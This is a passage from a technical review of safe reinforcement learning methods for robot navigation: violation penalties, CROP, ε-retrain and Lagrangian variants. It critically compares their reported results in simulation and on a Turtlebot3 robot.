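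The comparison between the two penalties has a different weakness. If the cost penalty is 1 point per collision, the violation penalty is never larger, and it shrinks as the policy improves. A milder penalty alone might let the robot reach more targets. Ruling this out would require scaling the cost penalty down to the same average size and repeating the comparison. But a milder penalty would not obviously explain the lower cost in the unseen arena, so the extra information in the violation rate may well have helped.

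Testing only the best model from each run makes all the methods look more reliable than they are, because someone who trains a single robot may not get a model that good. The paper does not explain how the authors picked the best model.

### On the real robot

Marchesini and colleagues also transferred their policies to a physical Turtlebot3 and published a video of it driving among obstacles. The video shows that the transfer is possible, but the paper does not report the number of runs, successes or collisions.

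Those numbers matter because a policy that performs well in simulation can still crash in a real room. In their 2025 study with the Turtlebot3, Marzari and colleagues averaged the results of ten real runs using the three best LPPO policies. The robot reached its target 72.7% of the time and collided 24.9% of the time. They then added a safety layer that checks each command before the robot carries it out. If the command would bring the robot too close to an obstacle or to a region where verification had found unsafe behaviour, the layer makes the smallest change to the speeds that avoids this. With the layer, the robot reached every target without a collision.

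In another study, Marzari and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as evidence that penalties can make policies safer. But they add that such methods provide safety only on average, which makes them unsuitable for ensuring safe deployment.

### What newer constrained methods add

Much of the recent work tries to fix the lag in the Lagrange multiplier. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, add a second charge that grows with the square of the excess cost:

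$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d) - \frac{\rho}{2}\,\bigl[J_C(\pi) - d\bigr]_+^2$$

The bracket is the excess over the threshold, or zero if there is none, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the threshold is 20 and ρ is 0.01. At a cost of 35, the squared term immediately adds 0.15 to the penalty on each further unit of cost. At a cost of 24 it adds 0.04, and at the threshold it adds nothing. This immediate penalty lets the multiplier adjust slowly without leaving the robot underpenalized. Ding and colleagues also make the multiplier respond to whether cost has risen or fallen since the last update. They trained simulated arms and four-legged robots this way, then transferred a policy to a real gear-assembly task, where it succeeded more often and pressed less hard on the parts.

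*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) addresses the same lag with a technique from control engineering. It reports a faster response and fewer breaches of the limit than earlier Lagrangian methods, with competitive rewards.

A steadier multiplier still controls only the average cost. If 95 runs out of 100 have a cost of 0 and the other five have a cost of 300 each, the average is 15, which satisfies a threshold of 20. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fits a separate distribution to the highest-cost runs and adds a margin for them before comparing the total with the threshold. The violation penalty has no such protection against rare high-cost runs.

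Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *ProSh*, go further and limit expected cost during training too. Their method gives the robot a cost budget and keeps track of how much remains. If the policy's planned actions would exceed the budget, the method mixes in the action with the lowest estimated future cost. The expected cost then stays below:

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}$$

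Here x₀ is the initial budget, γ_c is the discount factor for cost and Δ is the largest error in the learned cost estimates. With a budget of 20, a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest error of 0.05, the bound is 30. So the strength of the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the cost estimator, the component that Marchesini and colleagues wanted to remove.

A result in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) supports the 2023 paper's decision to put safety into the reward. The 2026 paper trains diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Applying a Lagrangian penalty directly to the candidate actions made returns collapse, permanently in one task. Training was more stable when the reward included an estimate of whether the agent was heading for an unsafe state. When the reward included only the plain cost, returns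 were higher but the policy kept breaching the safety limit. This fits the 2023 paper's criticism of plain costs, although the 2026 paper replaces them with a learned estimate rather than a violation rate.

None of this shows how the violation penalty would compare with the newer methods. Hamel-de le Court and colleagues compared ProSh with five constrained algorithms, but not with the violation penalty. Marzari and Marchesini left the violation penalty out of both the ε-retrain experiments and the 2025 Turtlebot3 study. In the 2025 journal article that develops the penalty further, Marzari and colleagues report fewer unsafe states and better performance than "existing methods", on standard benchmarks and in real-world navigation.

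## What happens when the safety rules are incomplete?

The violation penalty can only discourage behaviour that some safety property describes, and an engineer has to write the properties. Marchesini and colleagues admit that this is hard for machines whose dynamics are unknown, but even a small wheeled robot can collide in ways the rules don't cover. The forward rule uses a single laser beam. If the robot drives forward and clips the corner of a box with its left side, the front reading can stay high, so the forward rule doesn't apply. The left rule may apply, but it only forbids turning left, so the robot collides without breaking a rule.

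Marchesini and his colleagues address incomplete safety rules by adding a new rule whenever the robot does something unsafe. The program draws a box of fixed size around the unsafe state and forbids the action that the robot took there. It then uses this new rule, called an online property, alongside the handwritten ones.

An online property forbids only one action, although several may be unsafe in the same place. Suppose a robot drives into the end of a narrow passage. The new property forbids driving forward, so a network that chooses to turn left everywhere in the box has a violation rate of zero, even if turning left hits the side wall. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge this gap and keep the handwritten rules partly to cover it.

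A small box also has a drawback that they don't discuss. A network usually picks the same action in neighbouring states, so the violation rate in a small box will often be close to 1 or 0. Only a box that straddles the boundary between two preferred actions gives a rate in between. When the rate is close to 1 or 0, the penalty works much like the yes-or-no cost it was meant to replace. The main difference is that the robot isn't penalized for a crash caused by a random exploratory action its network doesn't prefer.

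### Three tests of the remedy

In one of two tests run in the arena with fixed, passable obstacles, Marchesini and colleagues compared two ways of setting the size of the regions. One version used the same interval size for every input, and the other allowed the target to be anywhere, as in the main experiments. The version with unrestricted targets did better, which makes sense because the target's position doesn't change whether a given move hits a wall. The constant-size version still beat the cost penalty, so the method seems to keep some of its advantage when the engineer knows little about the task.

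The second test counted how many properties applied when the robot was in an unsafe state. With only handwritten properties, the average was below one, so in some unsafe states none applied. The penalty formula has nothing to count in those states, so the robot could presumably drive through an obstacle without being penalized. With the online property, at least one property always applies. The average also grew during training, which Marchesini et al. attribute to rare cases where several properties overlap.

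The third test used no handwritten rules. It ran on Safe-DroneRun, a standard simulated-drone benchmark for which safety rules are hard to write. The boxes had a fixed size of 0.05, and the authors kept the training settings from navigation. Over ten runs, LPPO had difficulty keeping its cost below the threshold of 20 and performed worse than both penalties. The violation penalty gave the best trade-off between reward and cost.

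This is good evidence that the method can work without handwritten rules, at least on one task. However, the drone's commands are continuous, whereas the robot in the arenas picks from a short list of movements, so for the drone the authors forbid actions similar to the unsafe one "up to decimal precision". A policy could therefore lower its violation rate by changing a command slightly and still end up in the same unsafe state.

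### Collecting and merging rules

In the companion paper, Marzari and colleagues replace the single online property with a list that grows during each episode. Their method, Collection and Refinement of Online Properties (CROP), builds each property from the state one step before a collision, when the robot made the decision that led to it.

Each interval in the new property runs from slightly below the observed value up to that value. If a laser reads 0.06 and the box size is 0.05, the interval is 0.01 to 0.06, which covers obstacles at the same distance or a little closer. The same formula puts narrow limits on the target's distance and direction, even though leaving them open had done better in the test of region sizes.

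Repeated crashes in similar places would fill the list with near copies, so CROP merges similar properties. Two properties that forbid the same action count as different if the following holds for at least one input i:

$$\bigl(X_i \subseteq \psi \;\;\text{or}\;\; X'_i \subseteq \psi\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad |X_i - X'_i| > \beta$$

Here X and X′ are the two properties' intervals, ψ is a range of dangerous readings such as 0 to 0.09, and |Xᵢ − X′ᵢ| is the gap between the intervals. The experiments used β = 0.1. Suppose the leftmost laser interval is 0.95 to 1 in one property and 0.04 to 0.09 in the other. The second interval is in the dangerous range and the gap is 0.86, so CROP keeps the properties separate. If the intervals were 0.25 to 0.3 and 0.65 to 0.7, the gap would not matter, because neither interval indicates a nearby obstacle.

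To merge two similar properties, CROP takes the lower of the two lower limits and the higher of the two upper limits for each input. The last pair of intervals becomes 0.25 to 0.7. In this way small boxes can grow into a broader rule without an engineer. But the merged region also contains states between the two crashes that the robot has never visited, and the forbidden action may be safe in some of them. (Read literally, the printed algorithm never adds a property to an empty list, which is presumably a slip.)

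CROP empties its list of rules at the start of every episode to stop it from growing too long. The penalty therefore reflects only the current episode's crashes, and training doesn't produce a set of rules for checking the finished robot. Marzari and colleagues returned to five handwritten rules for that check.

### Fewer broken rules, far more collisions

The table combines the formal check, in which lower sums mean fewer violations of the five rules, with the results from an arena that the robots had not seen in training:

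| Training method | Violation sum, fixed obstacles | Violation sum, moving obstacles | Targets reached, unseen arena | Cost, unseen arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROP | 1.74 | 1.66 | 8.8 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 0.9 |
| Handwritten rules | 1.89 | 1.83 | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 84.9 ± 28.6 |
| Cost penalty | 2.58 | 2.17 | 8.4 ± 1.5 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |
| LPPO | 2.22 | 2.03 | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 2.1 ± 1.6 |

CROP has the lowest violation sums even though the check used handwritten rules that CROP had not trained on, which is more impressive than doing well on its own rules. But its lead over the agent trained with handwritten rules is only 0.15 and 0.17, summed over five rules whose individual rates often vary by 0.1 or 0.2 between runs. CROP also did slightly worse on the rules for turning left and right.

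The cost of 84.9 is much more surprising. The agent trained with handwritten rules had lower violation sums than the cost-penalty agent in both training arenas, yet its cost in the unseen arena was 35 times higher. Marchesini and colleagues do not explain this figure, and their table contradicts their statement elsewhere in the paper that "a lower violation value directly maps into a lower cost".

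A misplaced decimal point seems unlikely. The same agent's accumulated violation in that arena is 79.7, so the error would have to affect both columns, and a cost of 8.49 would still be more than three times the cost penalty's. A single outlier is also unlikely. If nine of the ten robots had a cost of about 2 and the tenth accounted for the rest, the standard deviation would be around 250, but it is 28.6, so nearly all the robots must have collided often.

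The gap in the rules may be the reason, since this agent apparently trained with only the five handwritten rules and no online property. If no rule covered a collision, the robot lost nothing by driving through an obstacle, which is often the shortest route. In the AAMAS paper, the agent trained with the violation penalty also had an online property, and it had a lower cost than the cost-penalty agent in the unseen arena.

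But the two experiments differ in other ways. The AAMAS robot had 11 laser beams and three main handwritten rules, while the later robot had 21 beams covering all directions and five rules. The AAMAS test also used only the best model from each run. Even the cost-penalty agent's cost was about ten times higher in the AAMAS test, so something besides the online property must have changed.

A low violation rate on a handful of rules is weak evidence that a robot will avoid collisions, because the rate covers only the regions in those rules and the robot can crash outside them. The accumulated violation of 79.7 does follow the cost, but we can infer little from this. The program computes a rate only after an unsafe event, so a robot that crashes more often will accumulate more violation almost automatically.

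### What the journal version adds

Marzari and colleagues combined CROP with the sampling method in their 2025 journal article. Marzari, in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, sets out this work at length as part of a doctoral thesis from 2026. The main theoretical addition is a minimum number of samples:

$$m \ge \frac{3}{\theta^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

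A textbook bound guarantees that the violation rate estimated from m independent, uniformly drawn samples is within θ of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. Under this bound, an error of at most 5 percentage points with 99% confidence takes about 6,360 samples. With the 10,000 samples used in training, the error is at most about 4 points at the same confidence. The bound is cautious, since Hoeffding's inequality gives the 5-point guarantee with only about 1,060 samples.

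The guarantee applies to one network and one region at a time. It does not show that the region is the right one, that the network will improve, or that the robot won't crash. It also doesn't help much with rare violations. Marzari concedes that the number of samples needed to detect extremely small violation rates can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

The penalty depends on the current network, which breaks the usual assumption that the state and action alone determine the expected reward. Marzari's thesis addresses this by adding the network's action distribution and the training step to the robot's observations. This correction slowed learning in the arena with fixed obstacles, so the main experiments leave it out.

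A preliminary experiment compared CROP with 15 handwritten rules, with and without one online property per collision. CROP reached the most targets and ended with the fewest collisions, so the later experiments left out the handwritten-rule agents, including the one whose cost was 84.9. The thesis's table for the unseen arena repeats the other three rows from the companion paper and adds two methods that also build safety into the reward. Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which sets the penalty with a Lagrange multiplier, reached 4.9 targets at a cost of 2.1. Penalized PPO (P3O), whose penalty depends on the gap between the estimated cost and its limit, reached 6.3 at a cost of 2.3.

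CROP beats all the others on both measures, but its lead over the plain cost penalty, which subtracts a point per collision, is small. CROP reached 8.8 targets against 8.4 and had a cost of 1.8 against 2.4. With ten runs each, both differences are smaller than two standard errors. The plain penalty gets most of the benefit in this test.

During training with fixed obstacles, CROP took longer than the other methods to reduce cost and violations. Marzari attributes this to CROP having to experience different kinds of unsafe behaviour before it can collect properties for them. The original complaint about cost signals, that the agent has to crash to learn, therefore applies to CROP too.

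By the end of training in that arena, CROP's violation rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than LPPO's and 4.5 points lower than the cost penalty's. Marzari converts the larger difference into 1,350 fewer collisions, but as in the companion paper, that number is 4.5% of 30,000 sampled states, not a count of actual crashes.

Marzari also notes that all the methods ended with similar average costs despite their different violation rates, and concludes that cost alone is probably not enough to judge safety. That could be right, since a robot may avoid collisions in one arena and still be prone to them elsewhere. But the similar costs could equally mean that the violation rate measures differences that hardly affect collisions. Only tests in new surroundings can show which explanation is correct, and the test with the agent trained on handwritten rules gave evidence against the violation rate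 as a measure of safety.

The new formal check used three handwritten rules and the best models:

| Training method | Mean violation rate, fixed obstacles | Mean violation rate, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| CROP | 1.01% | 0.03% |
| LPPO | 1.08% | 0.16% |
| P3O | 1.10% | 0.08% |
| RCPO | 1.14% | 0.16% |
| Cost penalty | 2.93% | 0.10% |

These rates cannot be compared with the earlier ones, because the authors had narrowed the rules' regions using information from CROP's own properties. That may also bias the check in CROP's favour. CROP leads LPPO by only 0.07 percentage points with fixed obstacles, and it broke the rule against turning right more often (1.81% against 0.5%). Marzari found that the LPPO robot obeyed this rule by staying in place.

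Outside navigation, the thesis tests CROP on SafetyBallRun, SafetyCarRun and a HalfCheetah running task, with ten runs each. CROP had the best trade-off between reward and cost, while LPPO sometimes exceeded its limit and performed about as well as the cost penalty. These tests did not include RCPO or P3O. On a real Turtlebot3, the robot using LPPO often clipped the corners of obstacles when the way ahead looked clear, while the robot using CROP took a longer, safer route. The thesis describes these runs but gives no success or collision rates.

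Collecting and checking properties added at most 30% to plain PPO's training time, which is similar to the overhead of the other safe methods. A more serious limitation is that the method needs inputs such as distances or speeds, where a small interval describes a set of similar situations. Slightly changing the pixels of a camera image adds noise to the same scene rather than showing an obstacle a little closer. Marzari also acknowledges that the method does not guarantee safe behaviour during training.

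### Practising where things went wrong

Marzari and colleagues presented a different use for unsafe regions at AAMAS 2025. Their method, ε-retrain, also draws a box around the state before each violation and merges similar boxes. With probability ε, it then starts a training episode inside one of these boxes instead of at a normal starting point, so the robot practises the situations it handled badly.

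In the experiments, ε starts at 1 and falls gradually to 0.5, so once the program has found a problem area, at least half of all episodes start in one. On theoretical grounds, the authors recommend letting ε fall to zero so that training doesn't get stuck on an unrepresentative set of starting points, but a minimum of 0.5 worked best in their search. They also prove that mixing the starting points preserves a known guarantee of steady improvement in reward, though not in safety. They note that this guarantee does not hold for most practical deep-learning algorithms.

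Marzari and colleagues tested the method on two running robots with speed limits, a power grid and robot navigation. The table shows how often Lagrangian PPO exceeded its cost limit during training, with and without the new starting points:

| Task | Lagrangian PPO | With ε-retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (running) | 57% of steps | 4% |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 33% | 0% |
| Power grid | 44% | 59% |
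| Navigation | 46% | 44% |

The gains were large for the running robots and negligible for navigation, while results on the power grid got worse. By the end of training, every method met its limit. On the running tasks, ordinary Lagrangian training led to higher returns at that point, which the authors attribute to the extra exploration that breaking the limit earlier had allowed. In navigation, ε-retrain led to higher returns at a similar cost.

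Adding ε-retrain to ordinary PPO also improved the results of a formal check of three problem areas in navigation. In the worst area, the estimated share of states leading to a collision fell from 0.59% to 0.22%. With TRPO, a related training algorithm, the results were mixed, and the share in the worst area rose from 0.8% to 1%.

An extended journal version, accepted in 2026, applies the idea to value-based algorithms. These learn from a store of old experience, in which the first steps after a restart could be too rare to have much effect. Marzari keeps those steps in a separate store and draws on both stores in each update. With this change, the value-based algorithm DDQN earned more reward at lower cost in both tasks tested.

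The violation penalty is based on the actions the network would choose in thousands of hypothetical states from an unsafe region. With ε-retrain, the robot restarts in such a region and has to act there. This requires a simulator that can restart from a chosen state, and it deliberately exposes the robot to danger, but the penalty follows the action that actually caused the trouble. It also helps with unsafe actions that online properties miss. For example, a robot that restarts at the end of a narrow passage can try driving forward in one episode and turning left in another, and it receives a penalty for each action that ends in a collision.
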